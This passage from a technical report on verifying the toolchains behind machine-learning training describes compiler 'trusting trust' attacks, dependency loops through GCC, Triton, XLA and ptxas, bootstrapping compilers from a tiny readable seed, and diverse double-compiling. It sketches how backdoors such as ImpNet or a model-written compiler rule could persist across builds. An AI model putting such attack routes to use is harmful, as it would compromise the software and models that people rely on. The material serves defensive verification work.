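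That last judgement may be too generous, because a corrupt tool can do more than its normal work. `tar` unpacks the source code of the next `tar`, and a corrupt copy could presumably add text to that source as it unpacks it. The added text would exist only in a temporary directory during the build. Nobody seems to have demonstrated this attack, but malware has altered source code during a build. In the SolarWinds compromise, an implant called SUNSPOT waited for the compiler to start and then rewrote a source file. A state should therefore suspect every program in the seed that runs during a build and can write to the files being built. The three conditions are more useful for deciding where to look first.

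### How to draw the map

Write X → Y if some copy of tool X writes or alters part of some copy of Y. If every version of every tool has its own place on the map, there can be no loops, because a program has to exist before it can help to make another. Jansen, in *A Full-Source Bootstrap for NixOS*, notes that the NixOS package collection has no cyclic dependencies and that all of it grows from one package of bootstrap tools. The loops appear when the verifier merges all versions of a tool into one point. For a small training stack in a distribution that strips its packages, the merged map looks like this:

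- GCC → GCC, `strip`, Triton, XLA
- `strip` → GCC, `strip`, Triton, XLA
- Triton → GPU kernels
- XLA → GPU kernels
- `ptxas` → GPU kernels
- GPU kernels → nothing

An attack can survive any number of rebuilds only if it travels around a loop. The stack has a finite number of tools, so an infection that keeps moving between them must eventually return to one it has already infected. In this example, the loops are GCC to itself, `strip` to itself, and GCC to `strip` and back. Triton, XLA and `ptxas` are not in any loop.

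To find the loops in a large map, the verifier looks for strongly connected components, which are groups of tools in which every tool can reach every other by following arrows. Textbook algorithms find them in time proportional to the number of points and arrows, so an ordinary computer could process even a distribution with tens of thousands of packages very quickly. A loop in the merged map is only a possible route for an attack, so the verifier then has to check, tool by tool, whether the old copy could actually change the new one.

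Most of the effort in drawing the map goes into finding every arrow, because builds use tools and files that their descriptions do not make obvious. According to Triton's *Installation*, for example, its setup script downloads ready-made LLVM libraries and links them in if it finds no LLVM on the machine. Somebody who "builds Triton from source" this way has therefore compiled only part of it. The instructions on Triton's project page for building LLVM separately require the exact version named in a Triton file, because LLVM's programming interface keeps changing. Triton also downloads and bundles a copy of `ptxas`, according to notes in Nixpkgs, the package collection behind NixOS. The packagers had to write a patch to stop the downloads, commenting that Triton tries to download every dependency even when nobody needs NVIDIA support.

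The simplest way to find such arrows is to block the network during the build, since a build that needs an undeclared file will then fail. NixOS builds run in a sandbox that excludes undeclared dependencies for this reason. Build systems can also list their planned steps. XLA uses Bazel, whose `aquery` command prints these steps for a given program. LLVM's *Machine Learning - Guided Optimization*, a guide to using learned models inside the compiler, uses that output to find every object file (a compiled piece of a program) that goes into the final link, but warns that this leaves out other object files from the build. The missing files would include those of any program that generates source code during the build, so a verifier should work from the full list of steps rather than the list of linked files.

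The arrows show only the changes that happen as part of a build. A corrupt Triton running with wide permissions on a build machine could overwrite the compiler there, as any malware could. The map is reliable only if each build step runs in isolation and can write nothing except its own output.

### Why GPU compilers do not copy themselves

Triton runs on the CPU but compiles GPU kernels, so it can't build the C++ of its own next version. An old Triton therefore has no chance to alter a new one. The same holds for XLA in ordinary GPU work and for `ptxas`. To survive a rebuild from clean source, a corrupt Triton has to be corrupted again by the host toolchain, meaning the host compiler, `strip` and the other tools that produce CPU programs.

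As in Thompson's attack, one trigger would recognise the host tool's own successor. The other would recognise Triton or LLVM and insert a payload, for instance ImpNet's detector. The malicious code would pass through two generations of tools before it affected a model:

corrupt GCC → rebuilt GCC → rebuilt Triton → GPU kernels → model

LLVM does two jobs, which need to be considered separately. Clang uses LLVM to compile C and C++, as LLVM's getting-started guide describes. Because LLVM is itself a C++ program, the copy inside Clang can build the next LLVM and meets all three conditions. The copy inside Triton compiles only GPU kernels and meets at most the first. If GCC is the host compiler throughout, LLVM is not on any loop.

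| Tool | Trusted as a ready-made copy first? | Does an old copy alter the new one? | Does the new copy repeat this? | How corruption could last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCC or Clang | Yes | Yes, by compiling it | Yes | It copies itself |
| `strip` | Yes | Yes, by stripping it | Yes | It copies itself |
| `patchelf` | Yes | Yes, by correcting its library paths | Yes | It copies itself |
| LLVM inside Clang | Yes | Yes, as part of Clang | Yes | It copies itself |
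| LLVM inside Triton or XLA | If the build downloads it | No | No | A corrupt host tool or download puts it back |
| Triton | If the user installs a ready-made package | No | No | A corrupt host tool or download puts it back |
| XLA | If the user installs a ready-made package | Only through one optional Clang feature | Only through that feature | Usually as for Triton |
| `ptxas` | Yes | No | No | Each release arrives corrupt |
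| NVIDIA's linker | Yes | No | No | Each release arrives corrupt |
| PTX compiler in the GPU driver | Yes | No | No | Each driver update arrives corrupt |
| cuBLAS, cuDNN | Yes | No | No | Each release arrives corrupt |

Outsiders know about the internals of `ptxas` mostly from reverse engineering. *Methodology*, a page from an unofficial study of version 13.0.88, describes it as an ordinary 37.7-megabyte program for x86-64 CPUs. The analysis software identified GCC as the compiler that built it. The same page says that `ptxas` contains no LLVM code, unlike `cicc`, the closed NVIDIA program that translates CUDA C++ and derives from LLVM. NVIDIA does not appear to have confirmed these findings, but they fit the general picture that a host compiler builds `ptxas`, which itself builds nothing that runs on a CPU.

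*Embedded ptxas* found a second copy in NVIDIA's linker, which joins separately compiled pieces of GPU code. The paper estimates that a complete copy of the `ptxas` compiler makes up about 95% of the linker's 25.2 megabytes of machine code. The linker uses this copy when it optimises across files or receives PTX. A state that replaced `ptxas`, or found a way to check it, would therefore still have to do the same for the linker's copy and the compiler in the driver.

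NVIDIA's tools also build part of PyTorch. Much of PyTorch's GPU code is handwritten CUDA C++, usually compiled with NVCC, NVIDIA's CUDA compiler. According to NVIDIA, NVCC splits each file in two, sending the GPU part through NVIDIA's own compiler and `ptxas` and the CPU part to whichever host compiler the user has installed. A self-copying attack on the host compiler and a compromised release from NVIDIA could therefore both affect the same PyTorch file.

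### Two kinds of corruption, two kinds of remedy

Let *c* be the old host compiler, *s* its source and *t* the source of Triton. In the notation used earlier,

new host compiler = *c*(*s*)

new Triton = *c*(*t*)

The old Triton does not appear in the second equation, so if the host toolchain, the downloads and *t* are clean, the new Triton is clean too, even if the old one was corrupt. In the first equation the old compiler is *c* itself, so a corrupt compiler can copy its corruption into the new one. A state has to break this loop from outside, with a second compiler of independent origin or with a seed that people can read. Helsing's *Trusting trust* describes a build environment built up from an audited 256-byte seed. Once the state has broken the loop, it can clean everything further down the map by rebuilding it in order.

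The state cannot write an equation for `ptxas` because it does not have the source. An attacker who controls what NVIDIA ships does not need the corruption to copy itself, since the next release can simply contain it again. The remedy is easier in that the corruption goes away as soon as the state stops using the corrupt file, but the state has little chance of noticing it. Comparing its copy of `ptxas` with other customers' copies would expose an attack on that state alone, but not one that gave every customer the same corrupt file. If the host compiler on NVIDIA's own build machines were corrupt, a self-copying attack could also run inside the company, where no customer could inspect it, and put its payload into every release.

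Tampering can also happen after `ptxas` leaves NVIDIA. A distribution that repackages the file may run `patchelf` or `strip` on it, and a compromised copy of either tool could alter it. The state should therefore compare the file on its training machines with the one NVIDIA published and account for every difference.

Most known attacks on build systems do not copy themselves through rebuilds. The backdoor in the compression tool xz, discovered in March 2024, got in through the tool's release process. A maintainer using the name Jia Tan had worked towards it for about three years. In *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, Malka (2025) argues that independent rebuilding could have exposed it. The Shai-Hulud worm did copy itself between JavaScript packages, by stealing maintainers' credentials, but each infected package contained malicious source code, so anyone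 could remove the infection by rebuilding from the original source.

Reproducible builds work well against one-off tampering because the second builder starts without the tampered part. They do not help against the corrupt `strip` if the second builder uses the same seed, because both builders then produce byte-identical infected files and the comparison passes. Malka and colleagues think that diverse double-compiling would also miss the corrupt `strip`, though this depends on whether the second build replaces only the compiler or the other tools as well.

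The seed therefore deserves stricter protection than ordinary packages. A thread on the NixOS forum, *Bootstrap-files updates amplifiy exploit of any package into exploit of every package*, discusses how an update to the seed could spread a compromise from one package to all of them. One participant suggested that a bot refuse changes to the seed files unless at least three members of a particular team had approved them.

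### A route from XLA back into Clang

XLA has one known way of contributing to a host compiler, which is through the small neural networks that LLVM can use in place of some hand-written rules of thumb. For example, a network can decide whether to copy a function's body into the place that calls it (inlining). Google developed the method, and Google Research's *MLGO* reports that two optimisations using it have gone into production.

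To build such a network into Clang, the LLVM guide tells users to install a TensorFlow package, which contains a compiler that turns the trained network into CPU machine code. TensorFlow is an older machine-learning framework from Google. TensorFlow's *What is tfcompile?* says that its ahead-of-time compiler is built on top of XLA, and LLVM's build script passes XLA settings to TensorFlow when it asks for the machine code. The build then links the result into the compiler. If that Clang goes on to build the next XLA, the map has a new loop:

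XLA → Clang → XLA

All three conditions could hold here. The TensorFlow package arrives as a prebuilt binary, XLA compiles a neural network that becomes part of Clang, and Clang builds the next XLA. No source describes an attack along this route, and it would be harder than Thompson's. A corrupt XLA would have to hide extra instructions in the compiled network that changed Clang's output when Clang later compiled XLA. But a verifier who assumed that machine-learning compilers never feed back into host compilers would miss a real dependency.

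The feature is optional, so a state can avoid the loop by building Clang without it. LLVM's developers are replacing the TensorFlow step with one that needs no outside package. This would remove XLA from the route but leave the trained network in it.

The LLVM guide lets the network make only decisions that affect a program's speed or size, not those its correctness depends on. Malicious weights in the network could therefore make Clang choose badly among legitimate options, and perhaps steer it towards an existing bug, but they could not insert a password into `login`, as malicious machine code around the weights could.

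Nobody can review the weights by reading them, and a build may fetch them from elsewhere. Google's *Infrastructure for MLGO* describes a setting that makes the LLVM build download the latest compatible network. When developers first proposed adding a trained network to LLVM, a reviewer on the project's code-review site objected to "an opaque matrix of coefficients nobody can reproduce". The reviewer wanted the training tool added first, and then wanted someone to reproduce the network independently. A state that insists on using learned optimisations could set the same condition.

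### When a model writes part of the compiler

A longer loop could arise if a model writes code for the compiler that will build its successor:

model → compiler source → compiler → next model

The first arrow already exists. A talk at the 2025 LLVM developers' meeting (slides in LLVM, 2025) describes using AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving programs with language models, on both LLVM and XLA. AlphaEvolve proposes a new rule for a compiler decision in C++. The toolchain compiles the rule and measures the result, and the score guides the next proposal. The pilot task is inlining to make programs smaller, because size gives a clear score. An earlier learned version of this optimisation is already used for Chrome on mobile devices and Google's Android search app.

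Whether an attack could travel all the way round is conjecture. The difficult step is from the compiler to the next model, because a corrupt compiler would have to make that model write a particular piece of malicious code when asked to work on the compiler, and write normally otherwise. ImpNet replaced a classifier's answer when a trigger appeared, which is much simpler than making a language model produce working compiler code that fits a changing codebase. The compiler might instead plant this behaviour in the model's weights during training, but no one has publicly shown this.

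Even a successful attack of this kind would differ from Thompson's, because the malicious code would have to appear in the compiler's source each time round, where reviewers could find it. The rule is a short piece of C++ in a marked block, which a person can read far more easily than the weights of a neural network. AlphaEvolve's score would not protect against a malicious rule, since it measures size or speed and such a rule might do well on both. Review offers less protection if people approve such changes without reading them, or leave the review to the same model that wrote the code. A state that accepts AI-written changes to its compilers should record which model wrote each one and have somebody else review it, preferably a person.

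## Growing a host compiler from a seed small enough to read

A corrupt host compiler can reinfect itself and everything it builds, so a state's first practical job is to obtain a C and C++ compiler built without any unread binary. This is hard because GCC is normally built with an older GCC. Wurmus (2017), in *Bootstrappable builds*, compares such software to a recipe for making yoghurt by adding yoghurt to milk. Most people accept the existing binary. The alternatives are to find an older version of the tool that something simpler can build, or to write a new implementation of its language.

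A bootstrappable build uses both methods. It starts from a bootstrap seed that a person can read in full, and each tool builds a slightly more capable one from source. If *c*₀ is the seed and *s*₁, *s*₂, … are the sources of the successive tools, then

*c*₁ = *c*₀(*s*₁), *c*₂ = *c*₁(*s*₂), …, GCC = *c*ₙ₋₁(*s*ₙ)

The chain uses no prebuilt GCC, so an attacker who wants to corrupt the final GCC must tamper with the seed, one of the sources, or the machine and software that run the steps. Nieuwenhuizen (2025), in *GNU Mes' Full Source Bootstrap fixes "Trusting Trust"*, dates the organised effort to a 2015 meeting where a few developers of the Linux distribution Guix set out to defeat Thompson's attack this way.

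### From hexadecimal digits to C

The lowest part of the chain is a set of small programs called stage0. Its seed, hex0, converts each pair of hexadecimal digits into a byte and skips comments. Programming in hex0 therefore means writing machine code by hand and calculating the length of every jump. The next few tools automate this work. Askayo, Štikonas and colleagues document live-bootstrap, a project that continues from stage0 to a small Linux system. Their examples show how one instruction, which jumps to `loop_options_done` if two numbers are equal, changes along the way.

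| Tool | How a programmer writes the jump | What the tool adds |
|---|---|---|
| hex0 | `74 14` | Nothing: the programmer counts the 20 bytes to the destination |
| hex1 | `0F84 %b` | One-letter labels, from which the tool works out the distance |
| hex2 | `74 !loop_options_done` | Labels of any length |
| M0 | `je %loop_options_done` | Names for instructions, which makes it a simple macro assembler |

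Programmers wrote each of these tools in the language of the one before it. They then used M0's assembly language to write `cc_x86`, a small compiler that handles just enough of C to compile M2-Planet, which handles more of C and can then rebuild itself. M2-Planet can also produce code for several processor families, whereas the earlier tools need a separate version for each. The chain next builds `sha256sum`, which computes a file's hash, a short value that changes if the file does. From then on, the chain can check its results against recorded hashes.

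The seed, hex0, needs a different kind of check. Guix gives a one-line command that uses two ordinary text tools to strip the comments from hex0's source and convert the remaining digits to bytes, which should match the seed. The seed also reproduces itself when it runs on its own source, but that proves little, since Cox's corrupted compiler passed the same kind of test. Unlike that compiler, hex0 does work that a person can do by hand. Each pair of digits is one byte, so a reader can compare the source with the binary without trusting any compiler, and can look up each instruction in the processor's manual.

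A verifier can still read the binaries of the next few tools, because a line of their source corresponds to a few bytes of output. That correspondence is much looser for M2-Planet, the first tool in the chain written in C. From there, the verifier relies on reading the source and on having checked the compiler that builds it.

### From a small C compiler to GCC

M2-Planet is still far too limited to compile GCC, so the next step uses GNU Mes, which includes an interpreter for the language Scheme, written in about 5,000 lines of simple C, and a C compiler written in Scheme. The interpreter runs the compiler, which builds a patched copy of TinyCC, a small C compiler. live-bootstrap then recompiles TinyCC several times to add features such as floating-point numbers, and eventually uses it to build an old version of GCC.

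The old GCC cannot build a new one directly. Since version 4.8.0, released in 2013, building GCC has required a C++ compiler, as Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* complains. The route in live-bootstrap is

GCC 4.0.4 → 4.7.4 → 10.4.0 → 13.1.0

Version 4.7.4 is the last one written in C, and it includes a C++ compiler. Version 10 is the newest that 4.7 can build.

Old compilers are only part of the work, because many source archives contain files that developers generated with another program and included so that users do not need that program. These files are text, but they are hard to review, and a malicious change in one could go unnoticed for a long time. Askayo and colleagues delete such files and generate them again, which can be laborious. Bison, a program that generates parsers, needs a parser that Bison generated, so they first build it with a handwritten parser, use the result on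 a simplified grammar, and only then use the real grammar. Perl takes seven versions, starting with 5.000.

### Two distributions that start from the seed

In April 2023 Guix became, as far as its developers know, the first distribution to build its packages from a seed that people can read. Its graph of more than 22,000 packages started from a 357-byte version of hex0, compared with about 250 megabytes for the original bootstrap binaries. LWN's *The Guix (almost) full-source bootstrap* (2023) rightly included "almost" in its title, since Guix still ran the first builds with a prebuilt 25-megabyte copy of Guile, an implementation of Scheme. A corrupt Guile could have altered the files that passed through it. Guix's developers disclosed this dependency and planned to remove it, and they also listed the Linux kernel as an unsolved problem. The 2023 chain worked only on x86, the processor family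 that Intel and AMD make.

Nixpkgs caught up in January 2026, when its maintainers merged a change that removed the prebuilt bootstrap tools on the x86 platforms it covers, according to a discussion in NixOS's *Nixpkgs Stdenv* (2026). Malka and colleagues had used those tools to spread a corrupt `strip` through an entire installer, and the change closed off that starting point to attackers. By May the new chain reached GCC 15. However, NixOS also records one maintainer's comment that live-bootstrap is "a lot more aggressive" about removing binaries and generated files. A state that can make the extra effort should prefer live-bootstrap.

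A NixOS maintainer also lists what the new chain still needs besides source: x86 hardware with its firmware, a running Linux kernel, something that does the work of the Nix package manager, and the seed.

### Auditing the seed and the program that runs the build

The defence company Helsing reports that it audited this seed for its own builds. The version of hex0 it used is 256 bytes long, with 84 bytes of headers, which tell Linux how to load the program, and 172 bytes of code. Helsing made 121 checks on these bytes and none failed. It then rebuilt the seed from the hexadecimal source and recorded the hash, so that anyone can tell whether a later copy matches the one it audited.

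Helsing listed every system call (request to the operating system) that the tools from hex1 to the small C compiler can make. The calls were only for files and memory, so the tools could not use the network or start another program. A compiler attack would still be possible, because it needs only permission to write the output file. Helsing's other check, which is more relevant to that danger, compared each early tool with independent versions of the same program, one in hex0 and two in different assembly languages, so that an addition to one of them would stand out. This comparison depends on the versions being independent, since a single author could put the same flaw in all three.

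The audit found no backdoor, but it did find some minor faults, including a slightly misnamed instruction and assemblers that carry on silently when an input file is missing. These findings are mildly reassuring because they suggest that somebody read the code. However, this is a company's account of its own work, and it does not list the 121 checks. The seed is short enough for a state to have two or three of its own people read it separately.

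Helsing also acknowledges that its bootstrap still depends on a toolchain from an existing Linux distribution. The chain runs inside Nix, which fetches the sources, starts each step and stores the results. Helsing built that copy of Nix from source, with fixed versions and hashes for all the inputs, but compiled it with the distribution's toolchain. If that toolchain was corrupt, it could have produced a Nix that tampers with the bootstrap. Helsing proposes rebuilding Nix inside the audited environment and comparing the result with the original.

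Jansen had already avoided the problem in an October 2025 thesis by starting without Nix. The build begins with live-bootstrap, whose seed is a 512-byte boot sector that boots without an operating system. The boot sector builds a tiny kernel from hex0 source, and this kernel runs the chain as far as TinyCC. TinyCC builds Fiwix, a small Unix-like kernel, and the chain continues under Fiwix to GCC and then Linux 4.14. Jansen extended the chain to build Nix, then used Nix to run a second bootstrap from the 256-byte seed to a complete NixOS.

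Three runs of the build in a virtual machine on an ordinary desktop computer each took between 17 and 18 hours. Jansen also completed the build on a laptop. This much computing time is negligible for a state. Keeping the sources available takes more work, because some files had vanished from their original addresses and others had changed and failed their hash checks. Jansen had to step in manually to finish the online version, so the reliable version downloads everything beforehand and runs without a network connection. A state should keep its own archive of every source file and check the hashes each time it runs the build.

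The starting machine must have an x86 processor and support an older boot method that some newer machines lack. Jansen used the finished system to compile a NixOS installer for ARM processors, which booted on a Raspberry Pi but could not build further packages there. A state whose GPU servers use ARM processors, such as NVIDIA's Grace chips, would have to compile the servers' software on an x86 machine or extend the chain to ARM.

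### What the machine-learning tools need beyond GCC

With GCC in hand, the next requirement is Python, because PyTorch, JAX and Triton all depend on it. Python's interpreter is mostly C, but Python scripts generate parts of its source. Askayo and colleagues begin with version 2.0.1, which has few generated parts, and rewrite the necessary scripts in C. Each version can then generate the missing parts of the next:

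2.0.1 → 2.3.7 → 2.5.6 → 3.1.5 → 3.3.7 → 3.4.10 → 3.8.16 → 3.11.1

This covers the interpreter and its standard library. A training stack also installs many other Python packages, which often include compiled parts that a state has to build from source too.

The chain in live-bootstrap does not include LLVM or Clang, but few steps appear to remain. Building LLVM requires a recent C++ compiler, Python and the build tool CMake. The chain supplies GCC and Python, and Jansen built CMake and its companion Ninja on top of them. A state should therefore be able to compile LLVM with the new GCC without downloading any binaries. PyTorch and Triton also use CMake, so the same tools work for them, provided that the state stops their build scripts from downloading prebuilt components.

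XLA is harder because its build system, Bazel, is written largely in Java. The standard Java compiler is itself a Java program, and building it requires an earlier version of Java. Wurmus found a route through abandoned software, starting with Jikes, a Java compiler written in C++, and SableVM, an old program for running Java. With these, one can build a second compiler, ECJ, and a free version of Java's standard library. With those and another old Java runtime, one can build OpenJDK, the standard open-source Java, through three generations of the IcedTea project. That route dates from 2017, and old software does not always build on newer systems. It also ends at a release much older than Bazel needs, so a state would have to build the later releases one by one.

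Even after Java itself is bootstrapped, its libraries must still be built from source, which Wurmus regards as partly a cultural problem. Java projects commonly download or bundle compiled libraries and build only their own code, and the libraries often have circular dependencies. Bazel uses many such libraries and is normally built with an earlier Bazel. Its developers offer a source archive that can be built without an earlier Bazel, but this does not by itself guarantee that every library inside came from source. A state that trains only with PyTorch and Triton can leave Bazel out, which is a reason to choose a framework before starting this work.

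Rust is harder to leave out. Some widely used machine-learning packages contain Rust code, including the ones that split text into tokens, and Jansen found that even a basic NixOS depends on the Rust compiler. Nixpkgs built that compiler from binaries supplied by the Rust project. In January 2026 a maintainer said this was no longer true of Rust or Go, which conflicts with Jansen's finding three months earlier. A state should check the build recipe in the version it intends to use.

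Builders can also start Rust from `mrustc`, an independent Rust compiler written in C++. It can compile an older release of the official compiler, after which each release builds the next. The Camlboot project did something similar for the language OCaml, whose source comes with a prebuilt compiler. The project wrote a compiler for a small part of OCaml and an interpreter for the rest, and used them to rebuild the official compiler without the prebuilt one. Writing a new implementation takes skilled work, but it can save later builders from building a long series of old releases.

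| Component | What needs it | Is there a route from the seed? |
|---|---|---|
| GCC | Nearly everything | Yes, to version 13 in live-bootstrap and 15 in Nixpkgs |
| Python interpreter | PyTorch, JAX, Triton | Yes, to version 3.11 |
| CMake and Ninja | LLVM, PyTorch, Triton | Yes, in Jansen's build |
| LLVM and Clang | Triton, XLA | Probably: the chain supplies the tools their builds need |
| Java | Bazel | Partly: Wurmus's 2017 route reaches an old release |
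| Bazel | XLA, JAX | Uncertain: compiled Java libraries are the main obstacle |
| Rust | Some Python packages, basic NixOS | Through `mrustc`; Jansen found that Nixpkgs used downloaded binaries |

### The machine underneath

Every step so far runs on hardware that somebody else made. Starting from live-bootstrap removes the need to trust an operating system during the build, but a state still needs an existing computer to write the first disk, and that computer could alter the files. The build machine's firmware, the software stored on its circuit boards, also starts before the seed does. Jansen considers malicious firmware the more realistic danger and points out that no software can prevent it. A corrupt processor could also run a clean compiler incorrectly.

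What a state can do is repeat the build on unrelated machines and compare the hashes. The check fails only if every machine produces the same wrong bytes. Suppose that each machine has a probability *p* of carrying the attack, and that these chances are independent. With *k* machines, the probability that all of them carry it is

*p*ᵏ

For *p* = 1/100 and three machines, this is one in a million. Machines with a common supplier do not have independent chances, however. If there is a probability *q* that one compromise affects them all, the figure becomes

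*q* + (1 − *q*)*p*ᵏ

With *q* = 1/1,000, the result stays at about one in a thousand however many machines the state adds. These numbers are only illustrations, since nobody knows the real ones. The state would do better to buy three machines that differ in maker, age and firmware than thirty of the same model. The chain runs only on x86, but the state could bring in a processor from a different designer by running the chain in an emulator on an ARM machine, though this would be slow.

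Some projects already make this kind of comparison routinely. The developers of Bitcoin Core, the main Bitcoin software, build it with Guix. In *guix* (2026), a discussion of a proposed update to the build, a reviewer posted the hashes from their own build for others to compare. Live-bootstrap includes the hashes of the finished packages with its source, so each run also compares its results with those from the developers' machines.

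Comparing the outputs of different machines only works if builds are reproducible, and not all packages are. Jansen cites research that found between 69% and 91% of packages reproducible, depending on the version of Nixpkgs. For the rest, a difference between two machines' outputs might come from an attack or just a timestamp, so someone has to investigate.

A state checking its own compiler by building it on several machines should treat a single differing result as an alarm, because the machine that produced it may be the only clean one. Accepting the majority result is sensible for a public network, where a few builders will always be faulty or malicious. Trustix, a tool announced by the software company Tweag (2020), lets users set their own rule for accepting a package, such as requiring that an overwhelming majority of builders got the same result.

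Firmware can be checked with a similar comparison. A reader's comment on LWN's *Bootstrappable builds* (2021) suggests taking several randomly chosen computers, removing their radios, and having each in turn read and write the chip that holds the firmware of the machine under test. A compromised computer cannot detect whether another will check the chip afterwards, so any tampering risks exposure. The method requires firmware that the state can build reproducibly from source, and most commercial servers do not come with such firmware.

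## Running diverse double-compiling on the host compiler

A state that has built a host compiler from a readable seed will still encounter compiler binaries built by others, such as the GCC that comes with a Linux distribution or runs on a supplier's servers. Diverse double-compiling (DDC) tests whether such a binary matches its source. The verifier rebuilds the compiler using a second, independent compiler and compares the result byte for byte with the suspect binary. Henry Spencer proposed the idea in a few sentences in 1998. Wheeler developed it fully, proved that it works under stated assumptions, and tested it on real compilers.

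### The procedure

Call the binary under test *c*_A and the source that supposedly produced it *s*_A. Some earlier compiler, the parent, must have compiled that source. The parent's binary is *c*_P and its source is *s*_P. The trusted compiler is *c*_T. In Wheeler's notation, *c*(*s*, *x*) stands for the binary that compiler *x* produces from source *s*, which was *x*(*s*) in the notation used earlier. DDC consists of two compilations,

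stage1 = *c*(*s*_P, *c*_T)

stage2 = *c*(*s*_A, stage1)

after which the verifier checks whether stage2 and *c*_A are identical. The suspect binary takes no part in either compilation, so nothing hidden in it can influence stage2.

Many compilers are compiled with themselves. GCC's normal build ends this way, so *s*_P = *s*_A and the verifier needs only one source. If the two sources differ, even slightly, the verifier needs both.

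Before starting, the verifier should run a regeneration check by repeating the supplier's own build to see whether it produces *c*_A again. If it does not, DDC will not reproduce *c*_A either, and the mismatch will not be evidence of tampering. Wheeler found that regeneration often fails because many organisations do not record everything that went into a build. Passing the check is not evidence that the compiler is clean, since Cox's corrupted compiler passed a check of this kind.

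Wheeler advises running the test on a computer that has no network connection and runs nothing else. The verifier should remove `ccache`, which saves the results of earlier compilations, because it could supply a file that the wrong compiler produced. A corrupt operating system might also show a clean *c*_A to anyone who reads the file but run a different one, so it is safer to shut down the suspect machine and read its disk from another computer. The record of the test should give the hashes of *c*_A and its source, because the result applies only to those files. Anyone judging whether a state has done the check should ask for these hashes and the build settings, and ideally repeat the run.

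Verifiers working from the first paper on diverse double-compiling have to correct a misprint. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010; first published in 2005) lists stage1, the output of the first stage, among the files that must be identical to *c*_A, but stage1 will normally be very different from *c*_A. Wheeler explains in *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that the paper should have listed the output of the regeneration check instead.

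### Why the final bytes can match

Two different compilers almost never produce the same code, and DDC doesn't need them to, though many people assume it does. Wheeler illustrates this with a C program that prints the result of 2 + 2. Two uncompromised compilers will turn it into different binaries, but both binaries will print 4. A compiler is also a program, and its output is another binary. Stage1 and *c*_P are compiled from the same source by different compilers, so their bytes differ but they behave alike. When each of them compiles *s*_A, the outputs, stage2 and *c*_A, should therefore be identical.

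As a toy example, suppose that a processor accepts every instruction in either a 2-byte short form or a 5-byte long form. The source *s*_A describes a compiler that is 10 instructions long and always writes the short form. This compiler is its own parent, so *s*_A goes through both stages. The trusted compiler always writes the long form. In the corrupt version of the *s*_A compiler, an attacker has added 4 instructions that copy themselves into any compiler built from *s*_A.

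| Step | Honest *c*_A | Corrupt *c*_A |
|---|---|---|
| Binary under test | 10 short instructions, 20 bytes | 14 short instructions, 28 bytes |
| Regeneration check: *c*_A compiles *s*_A | 20 bytes, same as *c*_A | 28 bytes, same as *c*_A |
| Stage1: *c*_T compiles *s*_A | 10 long instructions, 50 bytes | 10 long instructions, 50 bytes |
| Stage2: stage1 compiles *s*_A | 10 short instructions, 20 bytes | 10 short instructions, 20 bytes |
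| Is stage2 identical to *c*_A? | Yes | No |

Both versions pass the regeneration check, but only the honest one passes DDC.

Suppose that *c*_T carries the same 4 instructions. Stage1 then has 14 long instructions (70 bytes), stage2 has 14 short ones (28 bytes), and the corrupt *c*_A passes. If *c*_T instead carries a different attack on this compiler, with 5 added instructions, stage2 is 30 bytes and the mismatch exposes both attacks. Wheeler therefore uses "trusted" in a narrow sense, meaning that the verifier has good reason to believe *c*_T has no trigger and payload that would affect this one test. *c*_T can still be slow, full of bugs, or even malicious towards other programs.

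### What the proof assumes

Wheeler's main theorem states that if stage2 is identical to *c*_A, then *c*_A corresponds exactly to *s*_A. In other words, the binary does what the source specifies and nothing else. The proof is short:

1. *c*_T translates *s*_P accurately, so stage1 does what *s*_P specifies.
2. *s*_P specifies a compiler that translates *s*_A accurately, so stage2 does what *s*_A specifies.
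3. *c*_A is identical to stage2, so *c*_A also does what *s*_A specifies.

The first two steps each begin with an assumption. The verifier must also have carried out the two stages as described, obtained the real *c*_A, and compared the files with a trustworthy program. "Accurately" refers to the language the source uses, which may differ from the official standard. If *s*_P relies on GCC's extensions to C, *c*_T must support them, but it does not need any feature that *s*_P does not use.

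A second theorem shows that an honest compiler always passes the test, given some further assumptions. Without this result, the first theorem would have little practical value, since honest compilers might usually fail. The supplier must actually have produced *c*_A by compiling *s*_A with *c*_P, and *c*_P must match its own source. The parent compiler must also be deterministic and portable, which means that it gives the same output for the same input every time and on every machine involved. The trusted compiler does not have to be deterministic. Wheeler found the proofs with an automated program, prover9, and checked them with another, ivy, so a logical error is unlikely. The verifier still has to establish that the assumptions hold in a particular run.

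A mismatch means that at least one of the second theorem's assumptions is false, but it does not show which.

| What has gone wrong | What the verifier sees | Example from Wheeler's tests |
|---|---|---|
| *c*_T cannot handle *s*_P | Error messages in the first stage | Intel's compiler on several versions of GCC |
| An earlier compiler mistranslated *s*_P | A mismatch | A bug in tcc |
| The parent's output depends on its surroundings | A mismatch, possibly a different one each time | Two bytes that tcc never set |
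| The supplier's build differed from its description | A mismatch | A library that GCC did not rebuild |
| *c*_A contains something that *s*_A does not | A mismatch | A deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler |
| *c*_T, or a tool used on both sides, carries the same corruption as *c*_A | A match | None |
| *s*_P is itself malicious | A match | None |

The first five problems take up time, and four of them have benign causes. The last two are much more serious because the verifier sees a successful test.

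### Tests on tcc, Lisp and GCC

Wheeler's first test used version 0.9.22 of TinyCC (tcc), with GCC as *c*_T. It produced a mismatch, which he eventually traced to two benign causes.

x86 processors can store a small constant in one byte instead of four, and tcc contains a line of C that checks whether a constant is small enough. Because of a bug, tcc mistranslated this line of its own source. A tcc built by tcc therefore failed to recognise some small negative constants and used longer instructions for them, while a tcc built by GCC used the short ones. Both versions worked correctly. The other cause was a type of number that fills 10 bytes of a 12-byte space. Nothing in tcc set the last two bytes, so their contents varied with the environment. Wheeler made small changes to the source to avoid both problems, and the files then matched. To cover the original tcc as well, he treated it as a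 later version that somebody had made by undoing his changes, and read those changes to confirm that they contained nothing malicious.

This tested the procedure more than it tested tcc. GCC, the trusted compiler, had also built the oldest tcc in the series that led to *c*_A, so it was an ancestor of the compiler under test.

The second test showed that DDC catches a real attack. Goerigk had published two small Lisp compilers, one honest and one corrupt. Both produced identical code for a factorial function, and both reproduced themselves from the honest source. But when the corrupt compiler compiled a stub login program, it changed the word "correct" in the program's message to "incorrect". Wheeler ran DDC with an ordinary Lisp system as *c*_T. Stage2 was identical to the honest compiler and different from the corrupt one. A line-by-line comparison showed roughly 270 extra lines in the corrupt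 compiler, including the text of the login program, which an honest compiler would not need. A verifier examining the machine code of a large C compiler could not expect such an obvious clue.

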